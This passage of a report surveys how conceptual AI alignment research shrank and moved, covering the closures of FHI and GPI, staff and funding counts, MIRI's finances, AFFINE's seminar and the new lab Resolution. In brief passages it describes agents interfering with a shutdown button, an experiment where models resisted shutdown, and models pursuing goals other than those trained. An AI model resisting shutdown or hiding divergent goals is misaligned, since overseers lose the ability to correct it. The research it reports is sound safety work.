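Oxford has said very little. In a short statement, it said that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom reports a more specific reason, that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

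That reason is plausible but incomplete. By the end of the 2010s FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and brought in grants that needed administering. Even Sandberg accepts that the faculty's capacity was limited. Such a faculty might well refuse new grants and new staff, and an institute that was careless with forms would add to the burden. But a shortage of administrators does not explain why no arrangement for moving FHI elsewhere in Oxford succeeded.

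The best-supported explanation for FHI's closure is that the institute grew fast and paid too little attention to the small faculty it belonged to, and the relationship failed. It is hard to judge how the blame should be divided, because almost all of the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. There is little sign that Oxford had lost interest in big-picture thinking about AI, since within four months of the closure it announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty that promised such work. Lack of money doesn't explain the closure either. Short funding in FHI's early years did pull researchers towards projects that a grantmaker would recognise, but in its last years the institute had funds that it was not allowed to use.

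### A more conventional institute closes too

GPI began in January 2018. According to the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Global Priorities Institute*, Open Philanthropy provided £2 million and two private donors promised another £2 million. Open Philanthropy continued its support in February 2023 and later recommended two more grants for operating costs, together worth about £2.4 million.

The Global Priorities Institute aimed to favour projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. FHI could have shared that aim, but GPI pursued it in a more conventional way. Its philosophers wrote about how much weight to give future generations, or whether to risk everything on a tiny chance of an enormous good, and published in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Its economists and their associates published in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic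 Review*. GPI also ran 20 academic workshops and a programme for economists about to start a doctorate. Alumni of the programme went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

The first director of the Global Priorities Institute was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* (2023) that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. The institute published new research agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology in November 2024 and closed eight months later.

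*History of GPI*, the page that remains on the Global Priorities Institute's website, gives the closure date as the end of July 2025 but not the reason or who made the decision. Around the end of 2024, Vivalt resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, was to become acting director. Vivalt said at the time that funding was less freely available than before, but that a cut in GPI's fellowship programme was mainly due to the researchers' time the programme took up. Neither the resignation nor the tighter funding shows why GPI closed.

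### Did journal papers protect GPI?

Ough's history came out in the same month as the new agendas. In a footnote, he observed that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy and called the institute "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". He repeated the comparison in his book the following year, shortly before GPI closed.

Comparing the two institutes was reasonable while both existed. They belonged to the same faculty, shared a building from 2021 and had the same large donor, yet GPI could still recruit when FHI could not. So the faculty did not object in general to donor-funded research on humanity's future. Journal papers may not explain the difference, however. GPI did not have FHI's record of disputes over rules, and its director had not been the subject of a public scandal. FHI had also published a great deal in its early years, but the faculty still froze its hiring later.

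GPI's closure shows that a strong publication record is not enough to keep an institute open. The record may still have helped, for instance by keeping the faculty friendly for seven years. GPI may then have closed for a reason that more papers could not have prevented, such as the loss of a donor or the lack of a permanent director. Without knowing the reason, nobody can say whether the record failed to protect GPI or was irrelevant to its closure. However, FHI, the less conventional of the two, lasted more than twice as long, which counts somewhat against the idea that a strong publication record protects an institute.

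Publications may do more to protect researchers' careers than to keep their institutes open. A philosopher with papers in good journals can apply for posts at other universities, where hiring committees know how to judge a publication record. Someone whose best ideas were on FHI's whiteboards or in its private documents has less to show them.

### How much of this was alignment research?

Alignment was a minority interest at both institutes. The page announcing FHI's closure lists a selection of 61 key papers from its history, only eight of them under AI safety. Two of those eight are surveys of when experts expect various advances in AI. The selection reflects what former members thought important, not how they spent their time, and it omits Stuart Armstrong's work on utility indifference and the corrigibility paper he wrote with MIRI. But it fits the rest of the record. FHI hired its first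 technical AI safety researchers, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and its largest team later worked on governance.

Much of the early alignment work was conceptual. Bostrom and Armstrong developed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so its intelligence is no reason to expect it to be kind. Bostrom also argued for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and survival, because these help with almost any goal. Others at FHI studied how to confine an AI that only answers questions, or how a machine might infer people's values from their behaviour.

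In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler challenged the view of AI behind much of this research. He argued that people could get most of the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of specialised services, few of which would need to be agents with their own goals. If so, a theory of agents would matter less than MIRI supposed. It was easier to have such arguments at an institute with no fixed programme.

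FHI's alignment researchers also did experiments, and some of the best-known researchers left for industry long before the closure. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later led alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two of the institute's young scholars created a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers.

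Of those who stayed longer, Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI and is its chief mathematician. Drexler still works on AI governance and strategy. By 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI from its early years, and his former assistant Fin Moorhouse had joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is independent of the university. William MacAskill, from GPI, works there too. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new institute in Stockholm that works broadly on the long-term future. Most of these people still work on the future of AI, but only Armstrong clearly still works on technical alignment.

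GPI's list of publications has more than 150 papers, a few of them about advanced AI. Some were sceptical. David Thorstad, who later wrote *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argued at GPI against the idea that AI would rapidly improve itself to superhuman levels. The clearest alignment research was four papers by Elliott Thornley, one co-authored, on how to build an agent that people can switch off.

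One of them, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, addresses the shutdown-button problem that Soares and colleagues described in 2015. In it, Thornley proved that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to interfere with the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

Thornley's proposed solution is to drop one of those conditions, that an agent can compare any two outcomes. Soares and colleagues had trouble finding the right exchange rate between normal operation and shutdown. Thornley's agent has no such rate, because it prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. If it will run for an hour, it tries to do as well as possible in that hour, and the same goes for two hours. But it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two, even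 if the longer run is somewhat more successful, so it has no reason to use resources to delay the button being pressed. Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents to behave in roughly this way by rewarding them for varying how long they ran.

This is conceptual alignment research, and it went through ordinary academic channels. *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded journal, published the paper on the problem in 2024, and a technical AI safety conference accepted the one on training in 2025. A university institute could therefore support such work and see it published within a few years.

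But Thornley had the advantage of a problem that others had already made precise. Armstrong's first attempt at it, in 2010, was an FHI technical report, and the 2015 list of requirements came out at a workshop. Both came from institutions where researchers' jobs did not depend on journals. When GPI closed, the two papers that developed Thornley's solution in most detail were still working papers.

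## How many people and how much money has the field lost?

MIRI, FHI and GPI also did work other than conceptual alignment research, so we cannot tell how much of this research has stopped just from the closure of an institute or team. People who speak of a decline may mean that fewer people do this research than before, that those people make up a smaller share of a growing field, or that the most experienced of them have left. The available figures clearly support only the claim about a smaller share.

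### Counting people

The most detailed public count dates from September 2025. Its author listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research (on AI systems rather than policy) and recorded when each one opened, whether it had closed and what it mainly worked on. The author also estimated each organisation's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time employees count as one. The total for organisations still active in 2025 was 620 FTEs.

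Only four of the 70 appear under agent foundations: MIRI with 10 FTEs, Alex Altair's group Dovetail with 5, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. MIRI drops out of the count in 2024, which leaves 8 FTEs, or 1.3% of the total.

This definition is narrow. It leaves out the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose 4 FTEs look for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, and Steven Byrnes, who works alone and studies the brain for clues about how to shape an AI's motives. Adding them gives 13 FTEs, or 2.1%. A broader definition could also include Timaeus (8) and Simplex (2), which apply mathematical theories of learning to real networks, and PIBBSS (5) and ACS (5), which bring in ideas from other sciences. That would bring the total to 33, or 5.3%. Of the three figures, 13 is probably the closest if conceptual research means work done mainly by argument and mathematics,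 since several groups in the broadest count also run experiments.

Even the widest figure depends on how the author labelled each group. The count lists Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, under "multi-agent alignment", with 8 FTEs. But one of his groups is called Conceptual Research on Safe AI, and in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* he asks whether agency is a good way of thinking about AI in the abstract, which is clearly a question for agent foundations. Including the 8 FTEs would raise the widest total to 41.

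The opening dates also allow a rough comparison with 2020. The listed organisations that existed by then total 154 FTEs, and only two of them, MIRI and CORAL, meet any of the three definitions.

| Definition | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | 12 FTEs (7.8%) | 8 FTEs (1.3%) |
| Also ARC and Byrnes | 12 FTEs (7.8%) | 13 FTEs (2.1%) |
| Also Timaeus, Simplex, PIBBSS and ACS | 12 FTEs (7.8%) | 33 FTEs (5.3%) |

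The number of researchers fell by a third, hardly changed or nearly tripled, depending on which of three definitions is used, but their share of the total fell under all three. Agent foundations would have needed about 48 FTEs in 2025 to keep its 2020 share.

FHI is missing from the table because the count includes its 10 FTEs under miscellaneous technical research. Counting all of them as conceptual researchers would raise the 2020 figure to 22 FTEs, or 14% of the field, but would overstate it because FHI also did much other work. Even then, the number of conceptual researchers on the widest definition would have grown by half, while their share of the field would have fallen by more than half.

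The narrow figure rose to 18 by 2023, as Dovetail and Orthogonal opened, and then fell by more than half when MIRI left. The case for an absolute decline in agent foundations therefore depends almost entirely on that one departure.

### How far to trust the count

That entry is weak because the author gave each organisation a single staff figure for its whole life, so MIRI has 10 FTEs in every year from 2000 until 2024. MIRI grew a great deal in that time. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of MIRI's tax filings, lists 32 employees in 2022, though many of them were not researchers. In 2020, MIRI's main effort was still the engineering programme it had begun in 2017, so 10 is probably too many for agent foundations that year. With half as many, the field's share in 2020 would have been 4.5%, still more than three times its share in 2025.

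The same method inflates the total for 2020, because it uses 2025 staff numbers for Google DeepMind and OpenAI in every earlier year, when their safety teams were smaller. A lower total would make the 2020 share higher and the fall since then steeper.

The count also leaves out nearly everyone who works independently, as MIRI's agent foundations researchers planned to do after June 2024. When the author closed MIRI's entry, all 10 FTEs disappeared from the technical list, regardless of what those people did next. (MIRI reappears in a companion list of non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs that opened in 2024.) If all ten were still doing the same research full time in 2025, agent foundations would have 18 FTEs, the same as in 2023, though its share would still be only 2.9%.

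The same author's 2022 count of about 300 people did include about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, so comparing it with the 2025 count of roughly 600 understates how fast the organisations grew.

The author found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A reader who worked on technical safety at a university objected that this counted only people at AI safety organisations. The reader thought the total was much too low because many academics do safety work without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. The author accepted the point. The same reader suggested looking for missing organisations among Chinese research institutes, and another thought the list left out dozens of groups that do at least some work on AI safety.

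The list is missing some academics, so the share could be too high or too low. It omits philosophers such as David Thorstad and Elliott Thornley, but also many people who run experiments in computer science departments. A separate dataset suggests that there are many such experimenters. Its compilers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and the model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder.

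In the same dataset, 27 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 1.2%, concern agent foundations. This is close to 1.3% partly by luck, because researchers in agent foundations often publish elsewhere and much of their work appears only on forums. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, presented logical induction at a conference on rationality and knowledge. But 1.2% is hard to reconcile with a large body of such research in universities that the headcount missed, unless those researchers avoid these conferences altogether.

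The count lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, but removing either entry would raise the agent foundations share to 1.4% at most. Small errors about small groups have a larger effect. Altair put Dovetail's work in 2024 at an average of 2 FTEs over the year, whereas the count has 5. Dovetail had five named members, so the author may have counted people instead of working time, or the group may have grown. If the lower number still applied in 2025, the total for agent foundations would be 5 FTEs.

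### The annual reviews

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Arb Research, sorts the field by research agenda instead of by organisation and gives a rough staff estimate for most agendas. It is the third review in a yearly series.

Its section on theory gives one precise figure, 3 FTEs for Kosoy's agenda, which is close to the 2 that the September count gives CORAL. It lists six other agendas at "1-10" FTEs each, and one that the UK government's AI Security Institute pursues at 5 to 10. For agent foundations it gives no estimate, only a list of eight names, five of whom belong to Dovetail.

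The ranges add up to 14 to 73 FTEs, excluding agent foundations. This sum counts some people twice. John Wentworth and David Lorell, for example, appear under both corrigibility and the theory of how minds form concepts. The section names about 40 different people, but the list is incomplete, and some of them surely work on theory only part of the time. Still, both counts suggest that a few dozen people do theoretical or conceptual work, in a field of many hundreds.

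The reviews are much less useful for measuring change. An agenda could shrink from nine people to two and stay in the range "1-10". The reviewers also redraw their categories each year. In the 2024 edition, Dovetail had its own entry, with an estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs, but in 2025 it came under agent foundations, which has no estimate. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which the reviewers attribute in *Methodology* both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. The latest edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, so none of these estimates cover 2026.

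The reviewers admit another bias, which affects conceptual research more than most other research. They tried to include early-stage work that outsiders find hard to assess, but they mostly captured problems that someone can already write a paper about. They relied on public information and left out private documents and chat servers, so they could easily have missed Garrabrant in the winter of 2014. The September count is better in this respect because it includes an organisation's staff whether or not they have published anything.

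The two sources differ on the size of the rest of the field. Arb estimates that more than 500 FTEs, mostly at the large companies, work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its training or outputs. That is nearly as many people as the September count includes in all of technical AI safety. The count includes only 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Much of the difference must come from whether one counts the teams that make commercial models more helpful and better behaved as safety researchers. If one does, conceptual research is an even smaller share of the field.

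*Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and the September count gives 21% for technical staff. At 20%, a group that stays the same size loses half its share of the field in just under four years. A falling share therefore shows that most of the new people, or the organisations that hire, went into other areas, not that anyone left conceptual research.

### Following the money

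Of the three institutions, only MIRI has many years of accounts available. Its tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica collects in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, go back to 2010. The table starts in 2013, when agent foundations became MIRI's main focus. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The last column lists Open Philanthropy's awards by the year it made them, and a dash there means the figure is missing, not zero.

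| Year | MIRI's spending | Contributions from all donors | Net assets at year end | Open Philanthropy awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 1.78 | – |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 2.19 | – |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 2.26 | – |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 2.28 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 5.85 | 7.65 | 3.75 (three years) |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 5.52 | 8.91 | – |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 4.55 | 8.62 | 2.65 (two years) |
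| 2020 | 7.72 | 7.63 | 9.56 | 7.70 (two years) |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 25.77 | 29.61 | – |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 1.60 | 23.76 | – |
| 2023 | 6.88 | 1.20 | 19.66 | – |
| 2024 | 6.51 | 0.60 | 15.24 | – |

MIRI's spending is a poor measure of how much conceptual research it did. The whole organisation spent $5.1 million from 2013 to 2016, when agent foundations was its main focus and Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction. It spent more than that in 2024 alone, the year the team left. Spending rose steeply from 2018 to 2020, alongside the engineering programme. MIRI's highest-paid employee in each year from 2018 to 2021 was Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work on the language Haskell.

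Changes in research do seem to explain one drop in MIRI's spending, which fell by almost a third between 2020 and 2022. MIRI (2024) said in its end-of-year update that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. Spending rose again in 2023, but by 2024 its purpose had changed. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes its research as work "in service of AI governance goals". The three publications it lists are about the limits of AI evaluations, how to verify an international agreement, and what effective regulation requires. None of them is about agent foundations, although the agent foundations team was at MIRI for half of that year.

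Open Philanthropy was MIRI's most important institutional donor for several years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) covers the first two awards, $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. The third, made in February 2019, came to $2.65 million, including an amount added that November, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy made its largest award to MIRI, $7.7 million, in February 2020, with $6.24 million coming from Good Ventures and the rest from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

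These four awards add up to $14.6 million, about half of what MIRI spent from 2016 to 2021. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget in 2020 and 2021. No funding on that scale followed. From 2022 to 2024, MIRI received $3.4 million from all its donors and spent $18.7 million, drawing largely on its reserves.

MIRI's contributions in those three years are poor evidence that donors abandoned agent foundations, because MIRI did not hold a fundraiser. It had just received $25.8 million in a single year, more than two-fifths of all the contributions in its filings since 2010. Donors may have been willing to give if asked. The timing of grants also distorts the yearly totals. Open Philanthropy's award in 2020 was larger than MIRI's total contributions for that year, which suggests that MIRI recorded part of it later.

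The accounts also exclude researchers outside MIRI. Between them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and other donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, have supported other people and groups working on agent foundations, including AFFINE in 2025. Arb lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of Kosoy's agenda, along with two British government bodies and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Without a yearly total for these grants, nobody can tell whether total funding for agent foundations has risen or fallen.

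MIRI paid Garrabrant about $207,000 in 2023, including benefits. Ten researchers at that rate would cost about $2.1 million a year before overheads, less than a third of what MIRI spent in 2023. The two gifts MIRI received in early 2026, which totaled $12.9 million, would pay them for about six years, but MIRI had asked donors to fund its campaign and policy work.

Other parts of the field have grown quickly. METR, which runs experiments on existing AI models to test what they can do and how dangerous they might be, dates from 2023 in the September count and already has 31 FTEs. It spent $8.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It therefore outspent MIRI, which was moving its own money into policy at the time.

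### Experienced researchers

None of these counts can show whether experienced people have left, because an FTE measures only working time, whether the researcher is Garrabrant or someone in a first research job. Following individual researchers is more informative, though a few careers cannot represent the whole field.

Corrigibility research has lost some of its founders. Soares and Yudkowsky, two of the four people who wrote the 2015 paper, now campaign for a halt. Arb Research's review lists the third, Armstrong, under methods for training models and as an author of a paper on blocking harmful prompts. MIRI still employed the fourth, Benya Fallenstein, as a research fellow in 2024. Arb names seven people under corrigibility in 2025. None of the four is among them, but Thornley, Wentworth and Lorell are, so others have taken up the problem.

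Some of MIRI's other researchers moved to experimental work. Evan Hubinger was on MIRI's payroll until at least 2022, according to ProPublica's records, and in 2025 led a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. Jeremy Schlatter worked at MIRI in 2020 and later ran the experiment in which models resisted shutdown. Both still work on AI safety, so their moves are a loss only to conceptual research, and only if they would otherwise have stayed in it.

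The best-known researchers in agent foundations have mostly kept working in the field. Arb's review includes new work by Demski on trust between agents, a paper by Garrabrant and others on cause and effect, and results by Kosoy and Alex Appel that extend infra-Bayesianism. But a 2025 paper may rest on research done years earlier, and a list of authors does not show how much time each still has for the work.

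## Where is conceptual and theoretical work being done now?

Three former MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, became colleagues again in 2026 at Resolution, a nonprofit that opened that June under the name Sequent and has far more money than MIRI ever had. In the two years before that, MIRI's old team had no institution of its own. Most other people in agent foundations worked alone or in groups of five or fewer, and many still do.

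### Living on separate grants

Some of these researchers depend on grants from Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million of recommended grants, about 5% of it for agent foundations and closely related theory.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Years of one researcher's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 | 2.9 |
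| John Wentworth | $258,000 | 1.2 |
| AFFINE (two grants) | $244,000 | 1.2 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | 1.1 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | 1.0 |
| CORAL | $140,000 | 0.7 |

The last column assumes annual pay of $207,000, which is what MIRI paid Garrabrant in 2023. At that rate, only Eisenstat's grant would pay one person for much more than a year, though recipients in cheaper cities can make the money last longer and some have other donors. All of these grants were for general support, so the recipients could change direction without breaking a promise to the funder.

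Half of Eisenstat's grant was to go through MIRI, which had decided a year earlier against sponsoring the whole team. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were among the six evaluators who together recommended $251,000 of it, though the fund does not publish each evaluator's opinion of an application.

The small groups differ in how closely their work relates to present-day AI. Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL tries to prove what an idealised learning agent can be guaranteed to achieve, which connects it to the theory of machine learning. Alex Altair's Dovetail is further from present-day AI because it studies agents in general. Orthogonal was openly modelled on MIRI's view of the risks. Its founder, Leake, chose in *Orthogonal* to publish through unlisted posts by default, so a researcher there could work for a long time without showing outsiders anything. By 2026 two of Orthogonal's people were spending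 at least part of their time on AFFINE, which trains newcomers.

### AFFINE and the ILIAD conferences

AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, began as an attempt to provide a home for former MIRI researchers. In a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one of the people behind it wrote that AFFINE had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them but had received only relatively small amounts, and that it still seemed likely each researcher would have to apply separately. The commenter hoped that someone would start a more structured organisation, or join AFFINE and make it a better home for them.

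AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* asked donors for $179,520 to hold a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau, and for up to $1.6 million to support about ten of the participants for another eleven months. The organisers told applicants that they did not expect promising new research even within the full year. In February 2026 a private donor agreed to pay for the seminar, but not for the longer fellowship.

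Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought donors should pay for at least a small version of the fellowship. Benson-Tilsen argued that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, so much of what people gained in a month might go to waste. Johannes Mayer objected that the plan did not describe the most important skill, which is staying with a confusing problem when there is no obvious next step. Mayer had tried to teach this and found that students escaped into reading or linear algebra, where they knew what to do next. Mateusz Bagiński, who was designing the programme, replied that people first need to know which lines of thought have failed and why. He did not expect most of them to acquire the research skills even by the end of a year. Mayer later became one of the seminar's mentors.

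Thirty people attended the seminar, which ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, near Prague. The mentors included Demski and Kosoy. AFFINE published a retrospective a month later. Its most useful observation is that participants didn't believe the promise not to judge them on output, so they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and produce that. The organisers eventually solved this by saying outright that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing experimental, and nothing that anyone could make much headway on in a month. Participants taught each other most of what they learned, helped by an app where people could offer to explain a topic.

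Participants gave an average score of 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend the seminar, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. They had chosen to spend a month there, and the organisers were the ones asking. The organisers wrote that the numbers don't matter. It will take years to find out whether the seminar produced any researchers. Some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication instead, which the organisers first saw as a flaw in their selection, but they now intend to invite such people on purpose.

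AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January. It still hopes to start a longer fellowship, and eventually a hub that would create and support research organisations. To prepare all this, its three core staff asked donors for two months' pay at the minimum wage.

ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment that began in Berkeley in 2024, gives theorists somewhere to discuss unfinished work. In the discussion of AFFINE's proposal, Sandy Tanwisuth, who had worked with several AI safety organisations, grouped ILIAD with AFFINE and PIBBSS as a possible separate route into the field for exploratory research. But each conference lasts only days, and theorists need other funding for their work between conferences.

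### The British government's list of problems

Much more money is available for theory that starts from existing AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds researchers at universities and elsewhere. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round, and chose 60. The project and its partners had £27 million to give, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's gift as support for independent research and for "conceptual approaches" that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

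If the first 60 projects used the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000 (about $600,000), close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Eisenstat. But the Alignment Project requires more from applicants up front. UK AISI judged every proposal on its feasibility and "actionability", among other things, and its staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants explain more clearly how their work would lead to safer AI. Someone with a well-defined problem can explain this, but Garrabrant would have found it harder in 2014, early in the work on logical induction.

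Many of the problems in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* concern networks that engineers train every day. The questions include why some batch sizes work better than others, how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further, whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate, and whether the early part of training permanently sets some of a model's traits.

The list also includes older questions from agent foundations, in a more practical form. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and others asked whether training could produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. UK AISI asks whether such goals emerge in a distinct phase of training, and whether researchers could reconstruct them from saved copies of the model. Another problem, which builds on Kosoy's work, is to establish guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, because existing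 proofs often concern ideal reasoners that no computer could run.

### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, left to found Sequent with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and from the theory group Timaeus. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* in mid-June. Two weeks after launching, the founders renamed it Resolution because a friend's startup was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

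Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to be confident that it will be safe. Its founders doubt that the experimental programmes at AI companies can provide those reasons, since a company can test a model only in situations the company controls. They also know of no theoretical approach that is very likely to work by itself, so they plan to pursue several.

One of these is debate, a method that Irving helped to invent. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who could not have answered it alone. For some versions, researchers can use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to prove that honesty is the winning strategy if both sides play as well as possible. But training may stop before the systems reach that level of play, in which case the proof would not apply to them. The guarantee may also fail in a small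 fraction of cases, which is a serious limitation where one error could be a disaster. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, a system that makes a million decisions would fail about a hundred times.

Many settings of a network's internal numbers fit the training data equally well but can behave differently in new situations. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which relates the setting that training favours to the geometry of the "loss landscape", a surface that shows how large the network's errors are at each setting. Researchers could use a theory like this to decide when to intervene in training, and debate to help decide what behaviour to reward. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, is one of Resolution's founders.

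Two other theory groups, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Simplex, are also growing, according to Resolution. Among other things, ARC tries to estimate the probability that a network will do something too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Its research has produced conjectures in complexity theory that outside specialists can try to prove, so this work yields intermediate results more easily than a search for the right definition of an agent. Simplex applies computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics, to trained networks.

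Resolution soon had the means to do all this on a large scale. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will receive $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. By comparison, MIRI spent about $50 million from 2013 to 2024. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Within a couple of months, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to a recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people two years after its launch.

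Resolution's working terms are generous in some ways. Under Irving, a handful of research directors choose their own topics and hire their own teams. The extra $52 million does not depend on research results, and Resolution is advertising for an operations chief who can help sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". But the founders are in a hurry, because they think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. They intend to publish quickly and plan to raise larger sums once they have shown that AI systems can do much of the research.

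A researcher at Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, a famous theorem that singular learning theory relies on (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). The researcher and the agents first drew up a 112-page plan that followed the existing literature. The agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of code in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000.

In that case the theorem and its proof already existed. Resolution's founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. AFFINE's organisers expect AI to keep improving faster at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right question. But they also quote Demski, who felt that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 he could keep making progress in a way he couldn't before.

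### The old questions inside the new organisation

When Resolution launched, it mentioned agent foundations once in its list of research areas, under game theory. It also gave the field as an example of an agenda with distant goals but some ideas that people might apply to today's language models sooner than its inventors planned. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* has since announced a group of five: Jeremy Gillen, who wrote the announcement, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni.

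The team intends to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team, and Gillen lists logical induction and corrigibility among the work it wants to build on. Its current projects concern what concepts are, when one agent can trust another or treat it as legitimate, and whether game theory needs better foundations. None of these depends on how today's models work. Gillen also wants curiosity to guide the research, because a team that thinks only about averting disaster can easily drift away from the deepest confusions. In its announcement, the team promises plenty of exploration and sets no deadline for results.

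Gillen says that if superintelligence comes soon, this work "is unlikely to be very useful", and that efforts to delay or stop the race generally matter more. MIRI's leaders said much the same when they let the team go. Resolution, however, has built its whole plan around bets that may all fail, so it can host the work without much confidence that it will succeed. The team joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up its research, but worried that work on automation might also make AI more capable. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid that kind of research, and the announcement states that the team doesn't necessarily endorse everything else the organisation does.

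### Did theory move, or did a different kind grow?

These particular researchers have largely relocated. MIRI closed its programme, they got by on grants for two years, and most of the best-known ones found a richer employer. They are still working on recognisably the same problems.

It fits theory as a whole less well. Most of the new money and nearly all of the new posts are for work that draws on learning theory or complexity theory, usually applied to a trained network or a specific training method. These include the Alignment Project, the rest of Resolution, and Open Philanthropy's $1.65 million grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity. Resolution hired five people to work on agent foundations, about half the number that MIRI's team contributed to the 2025 headcount. Before that, the second reading, in which the newer kinds of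 theory grew and work on the older questions did not, would have been almost entirely right.

The two kinds of theory sometimes overlap. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants to define AI safety precisely and then build something that provably meets the definition, as cryptographers did for secrecy. RESI expects some impossibility proofs to show that researchers must reformulate the problem. Something similar happened with corrigibility, where no known design met all the requirements. But RESI also plans to produce protocols and working demonstrations along the way, which would give it results to show much earlier.

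Whether research on the older questions can grow again depends partly on whether newcomers can learn to do it. Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that they may make things worse for that group by hiring experienced researchers who would otherwise start new organisations. Gillen's team hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later.

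## Do short grants and publication-based careers push researchers away from long problems?

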